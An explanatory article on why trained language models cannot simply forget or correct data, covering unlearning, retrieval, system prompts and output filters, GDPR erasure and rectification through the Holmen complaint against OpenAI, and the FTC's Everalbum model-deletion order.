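# Honoring Withdrawals, Corrections and Changed Instructions After an AI Model Has Been Trained

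## Why a trained model does not follow a later request by itself

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After a developer trains a model on a large body of text, the model stays in use while people ask for their data back, journals retract studies, facts go out of date, and developers rewrite their rules for how a model should behave. A later request is any withdrawal, correction or changed instruction that someone makes after the model it concerns has been trained. The keeper of a customer database can follow such a request by finding the right entry and deleting or editing it, but a trained model contains no such entry because of how training works.

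### From text to weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that calculates with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's predictions are largely random. The training software compares each prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable next time. It measures the error on a text as the average of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. Training reduces this error over a vast amount of text.

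The software handles many texts at once. If θ stands for the full list of weights, one training step has the form

θ(new) = θ(old) − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ + h + d)

Each u is the adjustment computed from one text in the current batch. The term h carries momentum over from earlier steps, and d is weight decay, a standard precaution that shrinks all the weights a little. In Pythia, a family of open research models, one batch holds about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Any text in the batch can change any weight, and training keeps only the sum. The next step starts from that sum, so every later adjustment depends on the earlier ones. Reversing a single document's u afterwards would not remove the document's influence, because the later steps would also have been different without it.

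In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced this process for passages that Pythia models had memorized. They calculated how much an update from a given text raised or lowered the model's error on each passage, layer by layer. These effects were spread across the whole model and peaked in the lower layers. Updates from other texts repeatedly weakened the model's memory of passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, and repetition restored it. Other updates had little effect on rarer memorized passages, so these did not need restoring. Further training on other material is therefore not a reliable way to make a model forget a rare document.

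The same experiments suggest that editing the weights directly may help. By setting a very small set of them to zero, Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights from continuing the sampled passages word for word, with only modest damage to predictions on other text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that unlearning methods often failed to remove memorized text and also degraded the model, which counts against the idea that such text is stored in specific weights. The two findings may be compatible. In Eichin and colleagues' tests on models of up to a billion weights, switching off a single attention head (a component that relates words in a text to one another) was enough to stop the recitation, which looks more like disabling a general recall mechanism than removing one document. They also tested only exact wording, so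 a model that can no longer recite a passage may still be able to paraphrase it.

OpenAI's explanation adds that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from, which is right about the format but can mislead, because a model can still reproduce some of that text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a trained model as a fixed probability distribution over sequences of words. Most text has many plausible continuations, but when a model has memorized a text, one continuation is so much more likely than the rest that the model generates the original. With suitable prompting, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, generates an effectively verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter book. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build such models typically do not know precisely what a model retains or where.

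### Why deleting the source file has no effect

A model computes its answers from its weights and the text in the conversation. Anthropic tells people who ask about their personal data that its models cannot access the original training data after training. The weights stay the same even if the developer erases a document from its servers and the author takes it off the web.

When a user of Claude's consumer products switches off model training, Anthropic leaves that user's chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in runs that have already started and in models already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* OpenAI likewise told Canadian privacy regulators investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it considers "untraining" a model not currently feasible, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of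 the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). It responds to deletion requests by keeping a person's verified details out of ChatGPT's answers and filtering them from future training data. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, also warns in draft guidelines on web scraping that after training "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model".

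### Withdrawals, corrections and changed instructions

Later requests differ in what they require. A withdrawal ("stop using my data") requires that the data no longer influence the model. The standard for comparison is a model that never had the data, whatever answers that model would give. A withdrawal can therefore succeed without changing any answers if other documents carry the same information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that a deletion request under the European right to erasure might have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs.

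A correction ("this is no longer true") requires the model to give a different answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a retracted study needs to learn that it was retracted, so a model that has both the study and the retraction notice would serve that person better than one with no trace of the study. According to *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), revoking access to data may require proof that the data was removed, but a correction can be useful without formal guarantees if it works well enough.

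A changed instruction ("behave differently from now on") is a request for a new rule. It may come from a user, or from a developer that has revised its specification, the written account of how its model should behave. Often there is no single document to remove, because the old behavior came from many training examples. The new rule also has to cover questions that nobody has asked yet.

Researchers call the training data or knowledge that a request asks to have removed the forget set, and the remaining training data the retain set. Separating the two can be harder than the removal itself. Anthropic does not link personal data in its training material to individuals and has limited means of finding what relates to one person. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it acts on a request only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the requester, which may be impossible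 if the requester has a common name. Facts are even harder to isolate. Liu gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which appears in so many news articles, books and casual messages that no one could list them all.

### Four remedies and a stopgap

Retraining means training a model again without the forget set, or on revised data or rules. This replaces all the weights, so documents outside the new training data cannot have shaped the new ones. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" for removing data. It is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models, although Liu suggests that developers could collect requests and satisfy them together at the next periodic retraining. A retrained model can also produce text it never saw. If it has learned what phone numbers look like, it may still generate a number that the developer removed.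 In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers took passages that a model could complete verbatim, removed them from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them. Many of these had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments in the remaining data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting.

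Unlearning aims for a similar result with less computation. Exact unlearning produces the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced, usually by retraining only part of a model designed for this purpose. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to come close to that model, without guaranteeing a match. The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), calls such methods notoriously unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. Later versions also train on the retain set to preserve the model's other behavior.

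A retrieval override leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software fetches current information from an outside store, such as a database or the web, and supplies it with the question so that the model uses it instead of what it learned in training. OpenAI uses web search in this way to process correction requests, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. An item in the store is easy to change or delete, but the older version remains in the weights and can reappear in answers when the search does not run or finds nothing useful.

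The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer, or a business using the model, puts before every conversation. A system-prompt patch changes those instructions to correct the model's behavior without further training, so the model's weights stay the same. Bogen and colleagues consider such methods generally imprecise and say they may or may not work in practice.

The common stopgap is an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks or alters certain answers before they reach the user. OpenAI's blocklist of personal details is one example. When sensitive data, such as health details or political opinions, turns up in an answer, the EDPB expects developers to strengthen filters or restrict prompts right away and to consider unlearning in the longer term. A filter has to recognize what it blocks, so the system as a whole still holds information about it. Filters,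 system prompts and retrieval are part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads an open model gets the weights without them.

### Whether a remedy holds, and who can check

Reliability is how well a remedy works in ordinary use, when questions are rephrased, in long conversations and after further changes to the model. A single answer that omits the old address is weak evidence of reliability. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce the old address on one run and not on another.

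Verifiability is how far someone can confirm that the developer carried out the remedy, and it depends on who is checking. The developer has the training data, the weights and the records of each training run. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a hired expert, has only what the developer hands over or the law compels it to show. How useful that material is depends on what the audit has to establish. Liu observes that an auditor can test whether the model does badly on a fixed list of questions, but proving that the weights were not influenced by a given document may be impossible. The EDPB says the developer should be able to demonstrate that its safeguards for sensitive data work and should check them regularly.

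The person who made the request can usually see only the chatbot's answers. In the Canadian case, when OpenAI could not link information in its training data to the person asking, it would disclose only whether that person's name appeared in the data.

### An invented example

Suppose Marta Lindgren, a private person, has moved house. Her old address appeared in a club newsletter, and an online directory copied it. A local blog confused her with someone else and wrote that her employer had fired her for theft. It later published a correction. A model's training data includes the newsletter, the directory page and the original blog post, but not the correction. Lindgren asks the developer to remove the address, which is a withdrawal, and to fix the theft story, which is a correction. The developer also decides that its model should no longer give out the home addresses of private people, which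 is a changed instruction.

Before retraining, the developer searches the data for her name and removes what it finds. If the search misses the directory page, which lists her as "Lindgren, M.", the new model learns her address again. If the search finds all three documents, the new model contains nothing from them, though any copy of the old model still does. The theft story is gone too, but the new model can't correct a user who has heard it elsewhere unless the developer adds the blog's correction to the data. Removing her documents also doesn't teach the model a general rule about addresses, which requires separate training examples.

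Approximate unlearning would make the model less likely to produce the old address after her name, so a direct question would probably not reveal it. Asking who used to live in that house might still connect her to it, and the developer would have to test for that. Some trace of the documents may remain in the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how strong it is. Answers about other people in the same street may also get worse.

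A retrieval override works well for the theft story. The model searches the web, finds the blog's correction and bases its answer on it, though the link between her name and the theft stays in the weights. Retrieval can do harm in the case of the address, because the search may find the directory page. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may also search the web for its answers, and that removing information from those answers does not remove it from external websites.

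A general rule about private addresses fits naturally in the system prompt and would cover Lindgren along with everyone else. An instruction written for her alone is riskier. Liu points out that an instruction to forget an obscure person's address has to describe what the model should forget, and may leak it in later answers. An output filter, which like the system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, could block the exact address but might miss it if the house number were spelled out. The theft story has no fixed wording for a filter to match, and blocking Lindgren's name altogether would suppress the correction as well as the accusation, and would also block answers about any other Marta Lindgren.

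Afterwards Lindgren can ask the chatbot about herself twenty times without seeing the address. Retraining, unlearning or a filter could each produce that result, and she cannot tell which one was used. An auditor with access to the weights could run the model without its filter and system prompt to see whether the address comes back. Even the auditor would need the developer's training records to find out whether the newsletter was used to train the new model.

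## An erasure request to a chatbot maker under European and British law

In Europe, people who want a chatbot maker to remove or correct information about them can invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also applies in Norway, and the United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. A complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, shows what such a request achieves in practice.

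### The Holmen complaint

Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, and nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, but it was correct that he came from Trondheim and had three sons. According to the *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy cases on behalf of individuals, the age gap between the boys in the story was also close to the real one.

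Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer, which did not address his request. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune its model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

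By then, according to noyb's press release *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI had given ChatGPT web search and the chatbot had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. This looks like a retrieval override, but OpenAI had also released a new model in the meantime, so different weights may have played a part. The complaint itself says only that the new model might be less likely to repeat the story. The original conversation still existed.

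noyb argues that the false data may remain in the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Retraining would settle less than this suggests. Nobody has pointed to a document that contains the murder story, and ChatGPT appears to have made it up, so there may be no forget set to take out. noyb's concern is that ChatGPT feeds users' conversations back into training by default, so Holmen's own chat could have carried the story into the data for a later model. Retraining without that chat would remove this trace of it. The retrained model could still invent a different crime.

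The case has since moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's EU office is in Dublin. noyb had argued against this in its complaint, saying that the Dublin office had few employees, most of them in sales, and that decisions about the model came from the United States. The last entry in noyb's case log, dated 30 June 2025, names the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) as lead authority. Twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending. The GDPR requires a company to answer a request within one month, or up to three in difficult cases, but sets no fixed deadline for a regulator to decide a complaint.

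### Rectification, erasure and objection

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. Under the general duty of accuracy in Article 5(1)(d), the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use the data) must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb based Holmen's case on this duty. It did not invoke the right to erasure, although it wants a deletion among other things.

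The right to erasure, in Article 17, applies only on certain grounds. A person can demand erasure if the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, if it used the data unlawfully, or if the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information. Withdrawing consent rarely helps people whose data a developer took from the web, because the developer never had their consent. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), Europe's privacy authorities note that private developers often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This basis lets them use personal data without consent if their interest is lawful, the data is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

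People can object to such use under Article 21 for reasons relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure. The EDPB suggests that developers go further and keep an opt-out list, where people could give details that identify them on particular websites before any scraping takes place. This would work well for future models but would not change existing ones.

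The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a response to a public consultation, that a developer with an overriding legitimate interest can refuse erasure. The developer cannot refuse rectification on that ground if the person has evidence that the data is wrong. Someone like Holmen, whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer, therefore has a stronger claim than someone who would prefer the chatbot not to know their old address.

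Developers can apply these rights to stored files without much technical difficulty. Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes the usual practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback loops, but they do not retrain models that have already learned from the data. This is a reasonable remedy for an objection, starting with the next model. For someone who asked for erasure, it leaves the current model unchanged, and that model may stay in use for a long time.

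For corrections, the EDPB's draft extends the duty of accuracy to a model's output. A developer that expects its model to output personal data should consider the final result of training, to minimize the risk of incorrect output. This reading supports Holmen because it applies even if every training document was accurate. But minimizing a risk is a weaker obligation than ensuring that a particular falsehood never comes back.

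### Do the weights contain personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain none, the right to erasure does not apply to them.

The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model stores fragments of words and the numerical relationships between them, and that none of these fragments carries information about an individual. It said the model puts a name and a birthday together only when it generates an answer. The authority did not consider successful attempts to extract training text enough reason to treat the model as storing personal data. It concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Developers would still have to respect people's rights in the training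 data.

The evidence on memorization makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Lemley and Cooper cite an open model that can generate almost all of the first Harry Potter book, which shows that weights can hold a long text in a usable form even though no single number in them means anything. There is no technical reason why a passage about a person should be different. But copies of Harry Potter are all over the web, while most private people appear in only a handful of documents, and a model may have retained nothing specific about them. Whether a model holds someone's data may therefore depend on both the model and the person.

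In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the EDPB said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators examine the developer's documentation, so a developer that claims anonymity needs evidence for it.

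The ICO's December 2024 response is also conditional. Organizations need a way to fulfill requests covering the training data and, "if a model contains personal data", the trained model. Trade bodies had argued that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. They cited Article 11, which relieves controllers of some duties when they cannot identify a person. The ICO replied that a developer must show case by case that it cannot identify the person, tell the person so, and offer an easy way to supply more information. The ICO returned to the question of personal data in models in an October 2026 report.

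These views lead to different remedies. If Hamburg is right, a developer that deletes the training files and corrects or blocks the chatbot's answers has done everything the GDPR requires. Under the EDPB's opinion, an output filter can help a model pass the test on queries, but it doesn't prevent direct extraction from the weights. This matters most for open models, which people download without the filter. When a model fails either test, the rights apply to the model too, and the developer needs either a way to remove the data or a legal ground for refusing. The opinion also allows regulators to order a developer to delete an entire model it built unlawfully, as the United States has already done.

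Holmen's main claim holds whether or not a model's weights can contain personal data, because a sentence that calls him a murderer is personal data once ChatGPT displays it. The Hamburg authority would agree. His worry about what remains inside the model matters legally only if the weights can contain personal data. The opinion's tests also fit that worry poorly, since they concern data used in training and his story may never have been in the training data.

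### Output filters as a legal remedy

The ICO consulted on generative AI throughout 2024, and 28 organizations and individuals responded to the chapter on people's rights. Developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or technically impossible. They proposed handling correction and erasure in the application around the model, mainly through output filters. Civil society groups replied that a developer unable to uphold people's rights is acting unlawfully and must retrain its model on lawful data. They also doubted that filters would be effective, because users can bypass them with suitably worded prompts (jailbreaking). Several respondents mentioned machine unlearning, but mainly as a theoretical possibility.

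The ICO published its conclusions on 12 December 2024, announcing them in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024). It doubted that filters were enough, because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". Developers had given it no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. It warned that without effective tools for this, developers' use of personal data may be unlawful, depending on the legal basis. This is a strict position, but the ICO did not name a method that would satisfy it for a trained model.

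Paragraph 74 of the EDPB's draft guidelines of 7 July 2026 is more specific and sets out measures for each stage of a model's life. Before collecting data, the developer should define precise criteria and filter out sensitive material. Afterwards, it should delete any sensitive material it finds in its datasets, including on request when the person plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. During development, it should test how well the model resists extraction and put output filters in place. Once the model is in use, the developer should constantly monitor the model's output so that it can strengthen filters or restrict prompts as soon as sensitive data appears.

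Unlearning, or another process of equal effect, is relevant only "in the longer term", when it "should also be considered is necessary". The wording is garbled, but if the drafters meant "if necessary", the developer decides whether it needs unlearning at all. According to the next sentence, unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to output filters or retraining if technical progress produces ones that can guarantee the deletion of specific data. Approximate unlearning by definition offers no such guarantee, so it does not meet this condition however well it performs in tests. Exact unlearning could meet the condition for a model designed to allow it.

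Paragraph 74 covers only what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as data on health, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. The law generally prohibits using such data, and the paragraph describes what a developer must do to comply when it scrapes some by accident. These categories do not include old home addresses or criminal convictions, and the GDPR has a separate rule for convictions in Article 10. So the paragraph does not decide Holmen's case, and a developer cannot cite it as general permission to answer every erasure request with a filter. The guidelines are also only a draft for public consultation. Alex Jameson, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, still described them as a draft in mid-October 2026 in *Mind the gap*, a comparison of the British and European positions.

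The British regulator, the ICO, addressed the subject again on 8 October 2026 in a report called *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, it had selected 11 developers for supervision the previous year, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have changed their handling of personal data or promised to. The ICO paused its work on the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into that company's chatbot, Grok.

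Many of the changes concern what companies tell people. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports, for example, that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses personal data at each stage of development, and that Apple promised more detail about its training data and exclusion filters. The companies also committed to giving people better ways to exercise their rights. Heaton (2026), drawing on a press report, writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts that removing personal data from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

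In a passage quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law. In 2024 it had warned developers that they might be acting unlawfully. By 2026 it was also raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government and discussing whether the law fits the technology. These discussions could lead to changes to the law as well as to the models. The ICO (2026) is also working on a code of practice for AI, which could state what developers must do when someone asks for removal.

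The Irish regulator, which now leads on Holmen's complaint, published a statement on AI training on 4 December 2026. The DPC (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had now committed not to. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training and encouraged them to look up each company's procedure. The statement does not mention erasing or correcting data in an existing model.

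### Why regulators accept filters for now

Neither the EDPB nor the ICO treats a filter as equal to deletion. They tolerate filters mainly because they know of no reliable way to remove one person's data from a large model. The alternative would be to order retraining after each request or take the model off the market. The ICO expects privacy technology to mature and hopes that it will protect people better "while maintaining the utility and performance of AI systems". It therefore gives some weight to the models' usefulness, which plays no part in an individual's request for erasure.

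A developer can also put a filter in place within hours, and most of the harm to someone like Holmen comes from other people reading the answer. The measures in the EDPB's draft accordingly aim to prevent the dissemination of sensitive data as well as its collection.

noyb rejects this reasoning. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, it had requested the correction or erasure of a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb's position is that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally just as much as to data it shares, so a company that hides a false statement from users is still processing it. This is a sound reading of the law wherever the company does hold the statement. For a model it leads back to the dispute about the weights.

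### The comparison with search engines

Critics of filters say they only limit the damage, and often point to de-indexing by search engines as a real remedy. In its 2014 Google Spain judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, notes that web platforms can delete or de-index personal data on request, and asks whether deletion is possible once a language model has trained on it.

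De-indexing after a Google Spain request is more like a filter than the criticism implies, though. The web page stays online, and the search engine can still show the link for other search terms. The Court accepted a remedy that changes only what people see when they search for a name. Rejecting output filters merely because they leave the underlying information in place would be inconsistent with that.

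The better argument against filters is that they are imprecise. A link has a fixed address, so a search engine can drop it from the results for one name and leave all other results alone, and anyone can repeat the search to check. A chatbot composes a new answer every time, so a filter for Holmen would have the same trouble as one for the theft story in the Lindgren example. The accusation has no fixed wording to match, and the filter could also block a truthful denial, since that would mention the accusation too.

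Checking that a filter works is also much harder. Suppose ChatGPT still produced the false story in one of every 200 answers. If Holmen asked 20 times, he would have about a 90 percent chance (0.995²⁰) of never seeing it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, he would need about 3,000 clean answers in a row, and the result would hold only for the phrasing he tested. An auditor with automated tools could test many phrasings this way, but a private person could not.

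The comparison also matters for the legal argument, because the EDPB bases paragraph 74 on another judgment about search engines. In GC and Others (2019), the Court held that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice the search engine has to check its results for a person's name when that person requests it. The EDPB would extend this to developers who collect sensitive data incidentally while scraping, if the following conditions hold:

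- the activity has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- the developer did not intend to collect the data;
- it was difficult or impossible to know in advance whether the material contained such data;
- the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

The first condition may be hard to meet. The Court could be lenient with search engines because they can act on an individual request once it arrives. A developer that cannot do this is less like a search engine in the respect that justified the leniency. The EDPB partly makes up for this by requiring filters, monitoring and regular checks that they work, and it warns that the judgment is not a general exemption.

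Holmen's case also differs from a request to remove a link from search results. De-indexing leaves online a page that someone else wrote, whereas ChatGPT itself composed the accusation against Holmen, and no known web page repeats it. A filter that worked every time would therefore keep the story from other people more completely than de-indexing usually does. Holmen would have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it worked. He could ask what data the company holds about him under Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, but noyb reports that OpenAI does not comply with that right either.

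## The Everalbum order: deleting models trained on withdrawn photos

European regulators can order a company to delete a model it built unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has used the same remedy since 2019. Its 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo storage company, is unusually well documented. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so the case depended on what Everalbum had told its users. Americans had no general right to erasure that they could invoke instead.

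### What Everalbum promised and what it kept

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos online. About 12 million people had installed it since 2015. According to the FTC's complaint, users who tried to deactivate their accounts saw a message that they would "permanently lose access" to their photos and albums, followed by a second message with a button marked "DELETE". The company told several customers who wrote in to ask that deactivating an account would permanently delete everything stored on it. In its privacy policy, however, the company promised only to "try to delete" information on request.

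About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. Until at least October 2019, Everalbum deleted none of their photos or videos. It then began deleting the contents of accounts that had been deactivated for more than three months.

The FTC also accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition. In February 2017 the app began, by default, to group photos by the faces in them. A help page suggested that this happened only if the user turned it on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. When the company asked users whether to keep it on, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 who answered turned it off.

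### Four datasets of faces

A face recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a face embedding. Training adjusts the model's weights until photos of the same person give similar embeddings and photos of different people give different ones. This requires many pictures labeled by person. Ever's users had been tagging friends and relatives by name, which gave Everalbum such labels.

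Between September 2017 and August 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets. It did this four times:

| Dataset | Users left out because of location or consent | What happened to the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | None mentioned in the complaint | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | US and EU residents | Discarded after testing |
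| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Sent to a federal standards institute for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not switched on face recognition | Used in the app and sold to businesses under the name Paravision |

Each time, Everalbum's scripts skipped deactivated accounts. The company therefore kept the photos of people who had already left but, as far as the complaint shows, did not use them for training. But if someone agreed to face recognition in May 2019 and deactivated the account that September, Everalbum could already have trained its August model on that person's photos, and deleting the photos would not have changed the model.

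### What the company had to delete

Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines, counted from the day the order was issued:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings made from the pictures of users who had not expressly consented to them;
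- within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

The commissioners approved the order 4-0 in May 2021, which put the last two deadlines in early August.

The clause on models goes well beyond withdrawals. It covers models trained on the faces of people who kept their accounts, and it makes no exception for the August 2019 dataset, whose users had all agreed to face recognition so that the app could sort their albums. For any future training, the order required the company to explain each purpose separately and get consent for it.

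"In whole or in part" also removes the need to work out whose photos affected which weights. One user's pictures are enough to require deleting the whole model, including what it learned from public datasets. Deletion removes the data as reliably as any remedy could, because a deleted model has no weights in which a trace could survive. The company was free to build another model from other data.

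Everalbum paid no fine. The FTC (2021) explained in a letter to the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had commented on the draft order, that the law did not allow civil penalties for a first offense of this kind.

### Sworn statements and a one-sentence confirmation

For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later it had to submit a sworn report on its compliance with the whole order. It also had to keep records showing its compliance and hand over documents within ten days if the FTC asked. The FTC could interview willing employees and have its staff pose as customers. Any breach of the final order could lead to civil penalties, which the original deception could not. These powers are substantial if the FTC uses them, but the deletion clause itself required only the company's sworn statement, with no inspection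 by an independent expert.

The FTC agreed to the World Privacy Forum's request to publish the compliance report. By the time the report was due in 2022, the company had closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision. In the public version, Paravision confirms the deletions in a single sentence, saying that it sent the required statements on time. That sentence does not identify the deleted models or explain how the company searched for copies.

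Paravision states that the technology it sells was not trained on anything collected through Ever. It lists its sources as public datasets, employees who gave written consent, and images bought from suppliers who are required to obtain consent. The FTC had found that the August 2019 model was used in Paravision's commercial services, so the company must have replaced that model at some point. Paravision also reports that its technology ranked among the best in federal tests, so losing the old models did not put it out of business.

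A former Ever user could not have checked whether Paravision had deleted the old models. Face recognition models are built to work on people they have never seen, so a model that recognizes someone's face may never have trained on it. A researcher with both the old and the new software could compare the embeddings they produce. Identical embeddings would show that Paravision had kept the old model, but different ones would not prove that it had complied. It could have continued training from the old weights, and the resulting model would still count as developed "in part" with Ever's photos. Only someone with the training records could rule that out.

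### Model deletion from 2019 to 2026

The US law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms or equations derived from the data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

The remedy became common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its stores. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The deletion clause in the Everalbum order doesn't mention third parties, although Everalbum had been selling its technology to other businesses. In January 2025 the FTC finalized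 orders that, according to the law firm Hunton, made data brokers delete past location records and any "data products" developed from them.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order such deletions. Its final order against General Motors, issued in January 2026 over the sale of driving data, requires the carmaker to delete stored driver data within 180 days. The deletion clause in the *Decision and Order* does not mention models, and it lets General Motors keep data it needs for research and product development. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available.

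The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014 despite promising not to share such data. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require anyone to delete anything. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

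Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, twelve years after receiving them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. Everalbum's deletion came with a legal definition of the models it covered and a sworn statement about them, but the public knows about Clarifai's model deletion only through Trahan's office.

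### No order yet against a general-purpose language model

None of these orders concerned a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the FTC does not appear to have issued one that did. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* describes how the remedy would apply to a language model trained on improperly obtained data, but only as a hypothetical. Nothing in the Everalbum order's wording would prevent that use, since a clause about models developed "in whole or in part" with certain data fits a language model as well as a face recognition model.

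Deleting a language model would have very different consequences, though. Everalbum assembled four training sets in two years and discarded the results of two, and faces from its own app made up a large share of its data. In a language model, the unlawfully obtained material might be a tiny fraction of the training text, and deletion would take the model away from every person and business that relies on it. A regulator that considers whether a remedy is proportionate would have trouble justifying deletion for anything less than a very serious violation.

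Copyright law could provide another route to deleting models. *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes the US statute that lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and the items used to reproduce them. If a court accepted that a model which can recite a book contains a copy of it, this power might extend to the model. The $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors requires the company to destroy book files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but not its models.

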